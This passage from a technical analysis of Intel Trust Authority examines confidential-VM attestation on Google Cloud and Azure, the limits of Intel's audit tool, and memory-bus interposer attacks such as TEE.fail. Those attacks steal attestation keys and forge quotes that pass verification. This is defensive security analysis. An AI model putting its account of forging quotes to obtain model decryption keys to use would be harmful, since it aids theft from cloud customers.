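The `cvm_compliance_status` claim gives the result of the service's own check of MRTD. Intel lists three values for it: "gcp_compliant_cvm", "azure_compliant_cvm" and "not_provided". None of them means that a comparison failed, so a relying party can't tell from "not_provided" whether the service had no reference value or had one that didn't match. The relying party should treat any value other than the one for the expected cloud as unconfirmed. Intel doesn't list this claim among those a policy can test, so the key server should read it from the token.

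Intel's documents are inconsistent about whether Azure publishes reference values. Intel promised values from both Google and Azure in its March 2025 release notes. The July 2025 overview offers an import for Google only, but the June 2026 list of claims describes both clouds as publishing values. Microsoft may have started supplying them between those two documents, or Intel may have defined the claim before Microsoft supplied any. A customer on Azure should plan to record their own values until a token from their machine shows "azure_compliant_cvm".

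Even "gcp_compliant_cvm" doesn't prove that the TD runs at Google. The firmware files are public, so someone with their own TDX server should be able to start a TD with the same file and memory layout and get the same MRTD.

### The kernel

Intel says the cloud companies do not provide kernel measurements for Trust Domain Integrity, so customers have to collect them. This makes some sense, because customers can install their own kernels.

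The customer can instead rely on secure boot, in which the firmware refuses to load a kernel without a valid signature. This takes less work because the rule stays the same when the kernel is updated. It is also weaker, because any kernel signed with an accepted key will pass, including an old one with known flaws. With measured boot, the policy accepts only kernels whose hashes are on the customer's list.

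The evidence for either option comes from the event log, a file in which the firmware and later software record each item they load. The log is unprotected, so Intel's service checks it by replaying it. The service starts from the register's initial value, adds each logged hash in order, and compares the result with the register in the signed evidence. If someone had removed or changed an entry, the two values would differ. The service then reads the secure boot status and the kernel's hash from the log.

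Scopelliti and colleagues conclude that a verifier checking only the firmware can gain practically nothing from attestation. A malicious operating system on genuine firmware can put an attacker's public key in the report, and the verifier then opens a secure channel to the attacker.

### Google Cloud: the guest's kernel asks for the quote

On Google Cloud, the operating system in the TD gets the quote through configfs-tsm, an interface in the Linux kernel. A program writes its nonce, up to 64 bytes, to one file and reads the quote from another.

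The same quote contains the runtime registers (RTMRs). The customer has to trust that Google's firmware recorded the kernel evidence in them accurately during start-up. After that, neither the firmware nor the host can change the record, because software can only add to the registers.

In Intel's walkthrough for Google Cloud, the command for requesting a token includes the option `--no-verifier-nonce`, which leaves out the service's nonce. The corresponding command for Azure doesn't include this option. A customer who copies the Google command without adding their own nonce gets a token that can't show how recent the quote is.

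### Azure: a Microsoft layer inside the TD

Azure puts another program, the paravisor, between the hardware and the customer's operating system. Microsoft wanted customers to be able to move existing systems into CVMs almost unmodified, but ordinary operating systems aren't built to run in a TEE, so the paravisor handles the TEE for them. It runs inside the TD, so the TD's protection doesn't stop it from accessing the customer's data. It also provides a virtual TPM (vTPM), a software version of the TPM chip.

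*Crate az_tdx_vtpm*, the docs.rs documentation for an open-source library, describes how the customer's software collects evidence through this layer. The guest reads the TD's local report from the vTPM and sends it to Azure's metadata service, which returns a quote signed by a TDX quoting enclave. The guest also requests a separate signed quote from the vTPM. This quote covers the vTPM's own registers, called PCRs, which serve the same purpose as the RTMRs on Google Cloud.

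Intel's service then has to connect the two quotes. The chain has six links:

| Link | How Intel's service checks it | Who produces or supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| TDX quote | Signatures up to Intel's root certificate | Intel's hardware and enclaves |
| Firmware and paravisor | MRTD against a reference value | Microsoft |
| The vTPM's attestation key | The public key is in the runtime data, whose hash is in the TDX quote | The paravisor |
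| vTPM quote | Signature by the attestation key | The paravisor |
| Event log | Replay against the PCRs in the vTPM quote | The firmware and the operating system |
| Kernel and secure boot | The log's entries against the policy | The customer, for the reference values |

The third link stops a host from substituting its own TPM. Intel verifies the vTPM quote with the key embedded in the TDX quote's runtime data, so a quote signed by any other TPM would fail.

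Links three and four both depend on the paravisor. The TDX hardware attests to the paravisor's hash, and Microsoft confirms that the hardware report covers both the paravisor and the firmware. But the hardware does not attest to anything the paravisor reports afterwards. A malicious paravisor could sign any PCR values, along with a matching event log, and every signature would verify. On Google Cloud, the firmware only has to behave correctly while the TD starts, whereas Azure's paravisor has to behave correctly each time the customer requests evidence.

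A verifier outside Azure can confirm that the paravisor is unchanged and that it is running in a genuine TD. Without the source code, it can't determine whether the paravisor copies data out of the TD or reports the PCRs correctly. Microsoft has begun to address this with OpenHCL, an open-source paravisor. *Announcing general availability of Azure Intel TDX confidential VMs*, a February 2026 blog post by Microsoft's simranparkhe, says that Azure's newest TDX machines are its first CVMs to use OpenHCL. At the time, these machines were generally available in West US and West US 3. Verifiers would benefit fully only if someone independent built OpenHCL from source and got the same MRTD that the machines report. The post mentions no published values to compare with.

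Azure scored zero in the 2024 study because customers using its AMD machines could get only a report made at start-up, with no nonce, so they couldn't tell an old report from a new one. Azure's TDX machines seem not to have this problem. According to Intel, the runtime data in Azure TDs always contains a hash of the nonce, so the quote can be fresh, although the nonce still reaches it through Microsoft's layer.

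### Confidential Space

Google does more of the work in its Confidential Space product than in an ordinary CVM. It provides the operating system image as well as the firmware, and a Google program called the launcher collects the evidence and sends it to Intel. Google also supplies the reference values. Intel enforces them as the service's default policy for this product, and the customer cannot see that policy.

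Intel signs the verdict, but its service still relies on Google to publish the correct value for Google's own image. If Google published a wrong value, Intel's service would accept the image, and presumably Google's own verifier would too. Intel's (2025) statement that using its service "removes Google from the trust boundary" is therefore true of the verdict but too strong otherwise.

In the basic workflow, Google also controls access to the protected data. Google's workload identity pool compares the token's claims with the data owner's conditions and grants access if they match. A data owner who wants both the verification and the access decision to be independent of Google has to send the token elsewhere, such as to their own key server. Intel also names Amazon's identity service as a possible recipient.

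During Google's preview, Intel Trust Authority issues a token even if the image fails the comparison with Google's values. The only sign of the failure is that the `swname` claim contains "GCE" rather than "CONFIDENTIAL_SPACE", so relying parties have to check it. Intel plans to withhold the token in such cases once the preview ends.

### Who has the machine, and where?

*Proof of Cloud* (2025) points out that TDX assumes an attacker may control all of the host's software but has no physical access to the machine. Researchers have broken TDX's protection with equipment attached to a server's memory, and the company that runs the data centre can always reach its own servers. Flashbots, a blockchain research company that runs services in TEEs, concludes that a customer still has to trust the hosting company, at least to be honest and to maintain good physical security.

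The customer then needs to know which company that is, but a quote doesn't contain this information. It identifies a genuine Intel platform, which might be in a guarded data centre or, in Flashbots' example, someone's basement.

Google now offers a check for this. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* describes two parts:

1. The PCK certificate in the quote contains a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), which is unique to the physical machine. The verifier looks it up in a public registry of Google's TDX hosts. The record gives the machine's location and the date when Google last provisioned its attestation certificates.
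2. Google puts a hash of the virtual machine's project number, zone and instance ID into the TD's owner field, MROWNER. The verifier computes the same hash and compares.

The owner field and the PPID check are both necessary. The host sets the owner field when it creates a TD, so an attacker with their own server could copy the value from a Google machine, but that server's PPID would be missing from the registry.

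The result is still Google's claim about its own machines. The example record in Google's instructions also gives only a region, "us-central1", although the virtual machine is in the zone us-central1-c. The region would be enough to establish the country but not the building.

Intel's sample token supports only half of this check, because it includes the owner field (all zeros in the sample) but has no claim for the PPID. A relying party that wants to use the registry needs the quote itself, which it receives under the background-check pattern but not the passport pattern. It also has to know the expected project and instance numbers, because Google's tool gets them from a metadata server that only the virtual machine can reach.

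Flashbots has added Google's check to its verification software, but would prefer a method that any hosting company could adopt. It names Intel's Platform Ownership Endorsements as the best candidate. *Proof of Cloud* proposes another method, with a trial design for TDX on Google Cloud. The design also uses Intel TXT, which measures how the host starts, and is intended to expose an attacker who forwards a challenge to a machine elsewhere. It relies on the cloud company to issue certificates honestly, but not to keep the CVM's data confidential.

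### Refusal of service

A host can always switch a TD off. Scopelliti and colleagues note that the usual threat model for TEEs covers confidentiality and integrity but not availability. The host can also leave the TD running but cut it off from Intel by blocking the network or withholding the quote. It can withhold the quote because the quoting enclave runs on its hardware and, on Azure, the quote comes through its metadata service. For a workload that needs a token, being cut off has the same effect as the verifier being down.

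Refusal doesn't expose the model's weights, but slow patching can put pressure on the owner, even if the host has no bad intent. Until the host installs a fix, an owner with a strict policy must either go without service or relax the policy and send the key to a machine with a published vulnerability.

### Where does Intel host the verifier?

Intel hosts Trust Authority on other companies' clouds, including one that the service checks. Intel's service agreement of 12 June 2025 names AWS and Microsoft Azure as the hosts (Intel, 2025). Both host the service in the United States and, for the European Union, in Ireland and Germany. An earlier brochure from a partner, Noname Security (2023), describes the service as a set of small programs on a managed Kubernetes platform, a common way to run software across several clouds.

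The two names come from a schedule about personal data, such as customers' names and email addresses. The agreement doesn't identify the company that runs the part that checks quotes and signs tokens. Intel says that part runs in SGX enclaves. This suggests Azure, whose SGX machines Intel uses in its tutorials, but doesn't prove it. The agreement's data-protection terms require Intel to give European customers ten days' written notice before it replaces a hosting company.

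Hosting the verifier on AWS raises less of a conflict, because CRN, a trade publication, lists only Google Cloud, Azure and Alibaba Cloud as users of TDX, and Trust Domain Integrity covers only Azure and Google. Azure, however, may host the verifier that checks its own machines. To obtain Intel's signature, Microsoft would have to extract the signing key from an enclave or change the enclave's code, and SGX should prevent both. But a customer who chose Intel's service to avoid trusting Microsoft would then be relying on Intel's chips to keep Microsoft out of both the customer's own TD and the verifier.

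Sharing a cloud also means that an Azure outage could stop both a customer's workload and the service that has to approve its restart at once. Google Cloud customers are less exposed, since Intel does not name Google as one of the service's hosts.

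## Can anyone check the verifier itself?

Customers can audit a token from Intel Trust Authority to check whether the service that issued it was running the enclaves Intel expected. They can't learn from the audit what the code in those enclaves does, because Intel has apparently not published the code.

Intel promised an audit when it announced the service in 2022, saying the service would have "provable integrity of its verification processes", according to TechRadar's *New Intel service tackles a fundamental cybersecurity problem*. The audit, called Faithful Verification, is Intel's version of the self-attestation that the IETF's *RFC 9334* (2023) suggests for verifiers.

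### How an audit works

Intel Trust Authority consists of microservices, small programs that each do part of the work. Every microservice that helps make a token runs in an SGX enclave. Intel's *Faithful Verification tool* (2024) describes how the customer can check those enclaves:

1. When a microservice starts, Intel's system stores its quote, an ID for that instance, the patch-level data and the policy then in force in a "ledger-backed" database.
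2. Each token lists the IDs of the instances that helped make it, in the `verifier_instance_ids` claim.
3. The customer downloads a Linux command-line tool from Intel's portal and gives it the token and an access key.
4. The tool requests an audit report on that token from Intel's service.
5. The tool checks each instance's quote, using Intel's DCAP libraries and data from the PCS.
6. It compares each instance's measurements with the permit list, which is Intel's list of allowed measurements.
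7. If an instance passes both checks, the tool reports it as "faithful".

Intel keeps the records for two years and cannot produce a report on an older token. A customer who needs the evidence for longer can save the report, including the full quotes, to a file.

A relying party can run the tool before it releases a key. But Intel offers the check only as a command-line program, so a key server would have to start that program for every token, and many customers will probably audit only a sample. The IETF document points out that evidence can contain sensitive information, so an attester might want to check the verifier before sending any. Intel's tool can't do this because it needs a token, which doesn't exist until the attester has sent its evidence.

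### The sample report

Intel's sample report dates from February 2023, before the service launched. It has records for three microservices:

| Microservice | Likely job, judging by its name | Permitted version |
|---|---|---|
| appraisal-service | Applies the appraisal policies | v0.5.3 |
| quote-verification-service | Checks the attester's quote | v0.5.2 |
| tee-caching-service | Keeps copies of Intel's patch-level data | v0.5.2 |

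The permit list in the report covers these three and three more: an audit controller, the adapter for Microsoft's verifier, and a service that supplies policies. It gives one MRENCLAVE and one MRSIGNER for each, so that version of the list allowed only one build of each microservice. This is stricter than accepting anything Intel signed. All six appear to have the same MRSIGNER, which means a single Intel key signed them all.

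The tool prints three lines for each of the three microservices: the quote is valid, the instance passed the comparison with the permit list, and the instance is faithful.

The three instances registered on 2 February 2023, so the report, dated 7 February, relies on quotes that were five days old. Intel advertises the audit as proof that each enclave matched its policy "at the exact time the token was generated", but the sample only proves what each enclave contained when it started. If an attacker later exploited a bug in a running microservice, the MRENCLAVE in the ledger would stay the same.

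Intel's 2023 guide for relying parties describes a different process, in which a controller "periodically challenges" the microservices and records the results. Repeated challenges could show that an enclave was still running, but they would return the same MRENCLAVE even after an attacker had corrupted its memory. The sample has one registration date per instance and no later challenges, which fits the newer document's account.

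The 2023 guide also lists the attester's own quote as something the tool can verify, but the sample report has no field for it. To check Intel's verdict on a TD, rather than the enclaves that produced the verdict, a relying party can get the TD's quote and verify it again with DCAP. The patch grade may differ if the DCAP verifier uses the standard data.

### A failed audit

Intel also publishes the output of a failed audit. The tool first verifies the quote of the service that issued the audit report, with the warning SW_HARDENING_NEEDED. It then fails to verify the quotes of the appraisal, quote-verification and caching services. The tool reports that none of these three services is faithful, although all three pass the comparison with the permit list.

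The tool is right to reject them, because matching the permit list proves nothing if the quote is invalid. Anyone who knows a permitted MRENCLAVE can write it into a fake quote. The signature is the evidence that an SGX processor recorded the value. A script that searched the tool's output for "passed verification against permitlist" would therefore accept a fake quote.

All three quotes fail with the same error code, 0xe022. This looks more like a shared problem with certificates or data than three separate cases of tampering, but Intel's instructions don't explain the code. In a real audit, a platform that was in good order when the token was issued could also do worse later, because the tool checks old quotes against the PCS's current data, and Intel may have since revoked a certificate or announced a new vulnerability. The audit report includes the data Intel had stored, which dates from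 10 January 2023 in the passing sample. A customer could use it to work out how the platform would have done at the time.

Intel says its microservices contain the software changes that the SW_HARDENING_NEEDED warning calls for. Customers have to trust this claim because they cannot inspect the software.

### Is the code public?

Customers could find out what a permitted enclave does if they had its source code. According to the documentation for auditee, a tool for auditing SGX enclaves, anyone with an enclave's source can calculate its MRENCLAVE without an SGX chip. They can then compare the result with the value in a quote. This works only if the same source always compiles to exactly the same program.

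Intel has put its client libraries and key broker on GitHub, but apparently not the microservices that check quotes and issue tokens. The version names in the permit list, such as "v0.5.3-b3027a6-5132d8f", seem to include revision IDs from Intel's source repository. If so, Intel can trace each permitted enclave to its source code, but a customer cannot.

Intel's *A Trust Service Startup Inside the Chip Company*, a profile of chief architect Raghu Yeluri from Trust Authority's beta period, mentions that a few people suggested building the service as open source. Yeluri and his team thought that the basic attestation tools could be open but that the whole would succeed only as a "turnkey service" that somebody operates at scale. This is a good argument for Intel running the service but a weak one for keeping the code closed, because Intel could run the service and publish the code.

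According to the same profile, Intel brought in outside experts to "completely tear this thing apart, line by line of code". The profile doesn't name them or describe what they found. Customers can't tell whether the enclaves running today contain the code the experts read, because the experts didn't publish the MRENCLAVE of each build they examined. If they had, customers could look for those values in their audit reports.

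*TrustMee* (2026) proposes a verifier that keeps the code for each kind of hardware in a separate component and includes the component's hash in the signed result, along with the signer's public key if the component is signed. A relying party can refuse results from code it doesn't trust. Intel's tokens contain only instance IDs, so the relying party has to ask Intel which code they refer to. Under either design, a hash helps only if someone the relying party trusts has examined the corresponding code.

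### Where is the signing key?

Anyone with Intel's private signing key can forge a token. The API reference (Intel, 2025) gives the addresses of the public keys and the revocation list, but not the location of the private key.

Intel comes closest to answering this in its description of the audit tool. It states that all processing for a token takes place in TEEs, and that the service releases "protected assets" only to microservices that meet its policy. If the signing key is one of those assets, a microservice with altered code will not receive it. But if the service releases the key to new instances, the key must also be stored somewhere else, and Intel doesn't say where that is or who has access to it.

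Someone with a copy of the key could write a false token and copy the instance IDs from a genuine one. The ledger would contain valid records for those instances, and the tool could report them all as faithful. The sample audit report has no token ID or hash, so nothing in it ties the records to a particular token. Intel's service might compare the token with its own records before it issues a report, but its documentation doesn't mention such a check.

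Intel could close this gap by creating the signing key inside an enclave and putting a hash of the public key into that enclave's quote, much as SecretVMs do with their TLS certificates. It may already do this, but the sample leaves out the contents of the quotes, so it can't confirm either possibility. Even then, the tool's listed checks would not include comparing the public key with the hash in the quote, so a customer would have to do that separately.

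### Can outsiders monitor the ledger?

Outsiders can see only small parts of the ledger. Requesting an audit report requires a customer's access key, according to Intel's instructions on keys, and each report covers one token. Accounts are free, so a key is easy to get, but an outsider also needs a token to request a report on. Intel documents no way to read the whole ledger or to be notified when the permit list changes.

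This limits what customers can detect. Someone at Intel with enough authority could build a version of the appraisal service that always approves one particular machine, sign it, add it to the permit list and use it for a single customer's requests. The instance would still pass the audit. The customer might notice a new MRENCLAVE, but every ordinary update also produces a new value.

If Intel published each permit list in a log that it could add to but not edit, everyone could see every permitted build, and a build that served only one customer would be easier to spot. For now, customers can save their audit reports and compare them with other customers' reports. Two customers who used the same region on the same day should normally find the same permitted measurements.

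### The NVIDIA verdict

The audit doesn't cover the NVIDIA Remote Attestation Service, because Intel defines the instance IDs in a token as those of its own microservices. A successful audit could show that the expected Intel code handled NVIDIA's response, but not that the response was correct. Intel's tool does not check the enclave in which NVIDIA says its service runs.

The June 2026 token lists five instances, two more than the 2023 audit report lists. The additional ones may handle GPU evidence, but the token doesn't name them, and the customer would have to request an audit report to find out. If the customer uses the local verifier instead of NVIDIA's service, Intel's side appraises the evidence, and the audit could presumably include the microservice that does this. It would still not cover NVIDIA's reference values and certificate data.

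### Intel's evidence about Intel

The next table gives the likely outcome of an audit in several cases, assuming nobody has stolen the keys SGX hardware uses to sign quotes.

| What went wrong | Likely result of the audit |
|---|---|
| The cloud company hosting the verifier changed a microservice's code | Fails, because the measurement is not on the permit list |
| Somebody ran a microservice outside an enclave | Fails, because there is no valid quote |
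| The permitted code has a bug | Passes |
| An attacker took over an enclave after it started | Passes |
| Intel permitted a malicious build | Passes |
| Somebody stole the token-signing key and copied genuine instance IDs | Probably passes |
| NVIDIA's service gave a wrong answer about a GPU | Passes |

The audit is most useful against an operator who swaps the code, which matters because Intel hosts the service on machines rented from Microsoft and Amazon. If either company replaced a microservice, or a rogue Intel administrator did so without the power to change the permit list, the substitute would have a different MRENCLAVE. A saved audit report also contains signed evidence of which builds were running, which Intel would find hard to deny later. If someone discovered a serious bug in one of those builds, customers could work out which of their audited tokens it might have affected.

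The audit is circular as a check on Intel itself. Intel made the processors that run the enclaves and certified the keys that sign their quotes. It also publishes the patch-level data, decides which measurements to permit, keeps the ledger and wrote the tool. The audit can show customers who already trust Intel that its service was running as intended, but it gives no independent assurance to customers who suspect Intel.

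The tool is the easiest of these to replace. Intel has an API for downloading audit reports and publishes DCAP under an open-source licence, so a customer could write an independent program to check the quotes. Customers who use Intel's tool should confirm that Intel issued the certificate used to check its signature. Intel's instructions leave out this step, and the certificate comes in the same .zip file as the tool, so somebody who replaced the whole file could include their own certificate and the signature would still verify.

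NEAR AI (2026), which runs AI models in TDs, overstates what the audit can do. When it announced that it had adopted Intel Trust Authority, it said that the chain of trust now ends at the hardware maker and that "even that link can be audited". A customer can audit the code of Intel's service, within the limits above, but the audit depends on Intel's hardware and certificates being sound, so it cannot test them. NEAR AI also publishes the raw evidence from its machines, so outsiders can check the TDX quotes without Intel's hosted service, though they still rely on Intel's certificates.

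### The ISO 27001 certificate

Intel also points to an outside assessment against ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for how an organisation manages information security, including how it identifies risks and chooses controls to address them. The inspection company SGS first certified Intel Trust Authority to this standard on 4 September 2023, according to SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2023).

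The fourth issue, SGS's *Certificate US23/00000395* (2025), covers the management system Intel uses to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of its attestation and platform assurance services. It lists two sites, Intel's headquarters in Santa Clara and a development laboratory in Folsom, California, but not the cloud data centres where the service runs.

The certificate is the only evidence here from a named outside assessor, and it is relevant to some of the gaps in the audit. A well-run management system should, for example, limit who can use the signing key or change the permit list. But the certificate doesn't describe those controls, and it doesn't show that the microservices check quotes correctly or that their source matches the permitted measurements.

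The fourth issue was valid until 4 September 2026, and it is unclear whether Intel has renewed it. No later issue appears to be public. In November 2026 Intel's product page still described the service as certified, but gave no dates. The page links to Intel's certificate directory, but the directory already listed a certificate for the service in May, before the fourth issue expired, so the listing doesn't show whether Intel renewed it. A customer whose own compliance depends on the certificate should ask Intel for the current issue.

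## What happens if Intel's hardware keys are stolen?

Anyone who steals the provisioning certification key (PCK) of one genuine Intel machine can forge a quote for a TD that does not exist, and any verifier that relies on Intel's certificates will accept it. Researchers did this in 2025 with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Intel Trust Authority checks the same signatures as every other verifier, so its independence from the cloud provider does not protect against such a quote.

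### Three attacks on server memory

An Intel server processor keeps its encryption keys on the chip, but it stores a TEE's data in ordinary memory modules, encrypting the data as it leaves the chip. The encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address under the same key always produces the same ciphertext. Intel (2026) acknowledges that an attacker who sees the ciphertext many times can build a dictionary from it.

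SGX on PCs resisted this attack because it encrypted the same data differently on each write. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel gave up that protection on servers to increase how much memory it could encrypt from 512 MB to 1 TB.

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks that use an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a memory module and its slot. In WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, the interposer only observes the memory traffic. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* puts the cost of the device at under $1,000, and SC Media's *Intel SGX defenses threatened by novel WireTap intrusion* reports that the team obtained a machine's attestation key within 45 minutes.

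Battering RAM, developed at the Belgian university KU Leuven, interferes with the traffic instead, using hardware that the university says costs under €50. Intel's firmware checks for overlapping memory addresses before it enables a TEE. As The Hacker News (2025) explains, the device starts redirecting protected addresses only after this check, so the check misses it.

The WireTap team then extended its work to newer machines and to TDX in TEE.fail.

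| Attack | Target | Cost of equipment | What the researchers obtained |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | SGX on 3rd-generation Xeon processors with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | The machine's SGX attestation key |
| Battering RAM | SGX on the same processors, and AMD's SEV-SNP, with DDR4 memory | Under €50 | The ability to corrupt or replay encrypted memory and to extract secrets |
| TEE.fail | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | On Intel machines, the PCK, and forged quotes with the status UpToDate |

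All three attacks require physical access to the server. TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel, which the researchers modified to steer the traffic they wanted to see. A technician who could open the case but had no administrator access could not carry out the attack as published. The company that runs the server has both kinds of access.

TEE.fail is the attack most relevant to Intel Trust Authority because it covers TDX. Chuang and colleagues extracted the PCK from a machine with the status UpToDate and used it to certify their own signing keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report from any computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, puts the time needed at about 15 minutes and reports that the forged TDX quote verified as UpToDate even though its measurements were nonsensical.

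Key theft doesn't always require an interposer, so physically securing a data center isn't always enough to prevent it. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack on AMD's EPYC Milan server processors that recovers the seed from which the chip derives its attestation key. An attacker with the seed could presumably derive the keys for later firmware versions too, so updating the firmware would not help. The attack exploits flaws in AMD's security processor and fuse controller, so it doesn't carry over to Intel's chips.

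### Would Intel Trust Authority have issued a token?

Chuang and colleagues tried their forged evidence on several real systems, including BuilderNet (a part of the Ethereum ecosystem that uses TDX to keep its operators honest) and applications built with dstack. The forum post also lists a verifier by the company Automata that runs DCAP's checks on a blockchain. The BuilderNet instance was not in production, and the Automata test ran on a test network.

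Intel Trust Authority is not among the targets they name. There is little reason to think it would have done better, however, because every check it makes depends on data that the forger either controls or has stolen:

| Check | What happens with a forged quote |
|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Passes, because Intel really did certify the stolen PCK |
| Revocation | Passes until Intel learns of the theft |
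| Nonce and user data | Pass, because the forger can put the right hash in the quote |
| TCB status | UpToDate, if the key came from a fully patched machine |
| Debug flag | Passes, because the forger sets it to "off" |
| Measurements | Pass, because the forger copies the expected values |

A strict appraisal policy would not catch the forgery either, since it can only test these same values. A customer who sent the quote to both Intel Trust Authority and their own DCAP verifier would get the same answer from both, unless one of them had newer revocation data.

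A forger could decrypt the company's entire AI model. They would put their own public key in the quote, and the key server would encrypt the model's decryption key for them. The GPU evidence would not reveal the fraud, because the forger can borrow it from another computer, as the TEE.fail team did.

Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that a TEE is supposed to separate the party that runs the chip from the one that secures it and from the one that controls the data. A host with a stolen key can impersonate the chip, so the party running the chip and the party securing it are no longer separate in practice. This is a problem for Intel Trust Authority, whose main selling point is independence from the host, because the host is best placed to steal the key.

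How much this matters depends on the host. Microsoft or Google would risk a very large business by tapping a customer's server, and many people would probably have to know about it. A small company that rents out GPUs has less to lose. Some blockchain networks let anyone with a valid quote join from anywhere, so an attacker there may own the machine.

### Reading secrets without forging anything

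A host can also steal secrets directly from a genuine TEE without attacking attestation. Chuang and colleagues demonstrated this on Secret Network, the blockchain of SCRT Labs. Its validators, the computers that process transactions, all share one master key, and each keeps a copy in an SGX enclave. The researchers extracted a private key from one node's enclave and used it to obtain the master key, without needing the machine's PCK.

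A genuine quote doesn't protect against this. Even if Intel Trust Authority correctly verified that the TD was genuine, the host could still try to extract the TD's private key from memory and use it to decrypt the model's key. SCRT Labs's SecretVMs use Intel Trust Authority, but that doesn't make their memory harder to tap.

The verifier is exposed in the same way, because its own SGX enclaves run on rented machines. If an enclave holds the token-signing key in memory, the company hosting the enclave might be able to extract the key with an interposer. The company could then sign a token for any machine without a quote.

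A forger with a stolen PCK could also undermine Faithful Verification by producing a valid SGX quote that contains a permitted MRENCLAVE. The forger would still have to get the fake instance into Intel's system, and Intel may restrict which machines can join. If Intel later revoked the key, the audit would start to fail because the tool uses current revocation data. Customers who kept their tokens could find out only then that something had been wrong.

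### Intel's reply

Intel regards these attacks as outside the threat model. On 28 October 2025, it replied to Chuang and colleagues that TEE.fail "does not change" its earlier statement, which took the same position on WireTap and Battering RAM. It listed the affected processors as 4th- and 5th-generation Xeon and Xeon 6. AMD took the same position that day and said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

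Intel's technical paper on memory protection, first issued the following month, is more specific and covers two modes. The processor stores a short check value with each block of memory in cryptographic integrity mode, but not in logical integrity mode.

| Protection | Against software attacks, both modes | Against physical attacks, logical integrity | Against physical attacks, cryptographic integrity |
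|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Integrity | Yes | No | Partial |
| Replay of old data | Yes | No | No |

"Partial" confidentiality means that the encryption protects data from an attacker who sees each piece of ciphertext only once. That would protect against a thief who reads the memory after a forced restart, but not against someone who watches the memory bus while the machine runs.

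The paper also describes how programmers can protect sensitive values by mixing random data into them before the processor writes them to memory, and changing the random data with each write. Doing this only once merely makes the dictionary larger. The technique takes extra memory, and a customer would have to apply it to all software that handles secrets, including third-party cryptographic libraries.

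Intel could use the technique in its own enclaves to make the PCK harder to extract. Chuang and colleagues argue that this would not be enough, and their attack on Secret Network supports this, because they took a key directly from the application's enclave. They report that, according to Intel, no microcode update can change the encryption engine in existing processors. They expect interposers to remain a threat for the foreseeable future.

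The researchers do not dispute that Intel had excluded physical attacks, but they object that people use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator, while the hardware makers rely on the operator for physical security. They say users "must ensure they trust their cloud".

Intel's position is defensible for a customer who mainly fears an intruder taking over the hypervisor remotely, because TDX and a verifier outside the intruder's control still protect against that attack. The position is harder to reconcile with how Intel markets the service. A customer who reads that the verifier is "operator-independent" could easily conclude that they no longer have to trust the operator, but under Intel's own threat model they must still trust the operator with the hardware.

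### What a TCB recovery can repair

A TCB recovery, Intel's usual response to a flaw, works well for flaws that an update can fix. One example is INTEL-SA-01367, a high-severity flaw in the memory subsystem of some Xeon 6 processors. Intel (2025) says it may let an attacker gain extra privileges when SGX or TDX is in use. Intel released microcode to mitigate it.

A recovery can also deal with keys that leaked through the flaw. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that attestation keys change with every TCB update. The old key's certificate still lists the old version numbers, so once Intel requires newer ones, quotes signed with that key no longer count as UpToDate.

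A recovery is much less effective against an interposer. As the version numbers of a key stolen in 2025 became outdated, a relying party that requires UpToDate would eventually refuse the key. But the thief could install the update, repeat the attack and get the new key. Intel has no new version of the encryption engine to require, so a vulnerable machine keeps its UpToDate status as long as its operator installs the ordinary patches. The status is correct by Intel's definition, but the relying party can't tell from it that the machine is vulnerable.

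Even for flaws that Intel can fix, verifiers that use Intel's standard data, unlike Intel Trust Authority, normally wait 12 months to enforce a recovery. In September 2024, Fortanix, which sells confidential-computing software, complained to Intel that this window was "much longer than industry-standard patching timelines". Intel later began publishing a list of its data-set numbers, and Fortanix advises verifier operators to check that the number is recent enough. Otherwise a verifier might accept an older file, validly signed by Intel, that still rates an unpatched machine as UpToDate. Relying parties can make the same check on Intel Trust Authority's tokens because the TDX section includes the number.

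### Revoking a single key

If Intel can identify a stolen key, it can add the key's certificate to its revocation list. It did this after the TEE.fail attack, in which researchers set up a bot that produced fake attestations with a genuine key. Intel asked everyone who runs a verifier to use a revocation list from after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025, 12 days after the attack became public. With the new list, a verifier should reject the bot's attestations.

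Even then, not every verifier would have rejected the fake quotes. The sample verification tool that the researchers supplied with the bot used a stored copy of the old list, so the quotes continued to pass. Any verifier that caches Intel's data could have the same problem until its next refresh. Customers of Intel Trust Authority don't have to manage this themselves, which is an advantage of a hosted service, provided that Intel refreshes its own copy promptly.

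This was also an unusually easy case, because the academics who stole the key reported their work to Intel and then let the public use the key. A criminal or a dishonest host would keep the theft secret and might use the key only once, for a valuable model. Intel invites people to report keys they suspect are being misused, but a forged quote looks the same as a real one, so a victim would have little to report. A large verifier could look for patterns, such as one machine's ID appearing in an implausible number of requests. Intel Trust Authority would be well placed to do this, although Intel doesn't appear to advertise it.

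Revocation also cannot take back the model's decryption key once the key server has released it. After that, the owner can only re-encrypt future versions of the model.

### Lists of machines in guarded places

Since the hardware will not change soon, most proposed remedies are attempts to establish where a machine is or who owns it. Like Google's registry of TDX hosts, they use the machine's ID in the PCK certificate. An attacker who steals a key from a server at home can forge everything in the quote but can't change the ID in the certificate, because Intel signed it. A relying party that accepts only IDs on a list of machines in guarded data centres will therefore reject the forged quote.

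Intel's own proposal is the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE), a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), a draft submitted to the IETF, sets out a format for it. The owner, cloud company or fleet manager signs the statement, not Intel. If the platform instance ID in the statement matches the one in the evidence, the verifier adds the owner's name to its results.

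This could fit Intel Trust Authority well. The service's sample token has a `platform_instance_id` claim of 32 hexadecimal digits, or 16 bytes, one of the two lengths the draft allows. If this is the same identifier the draft uses, a key server could check a POE against a token without seeing the quote, which it can't do with Google's registry.

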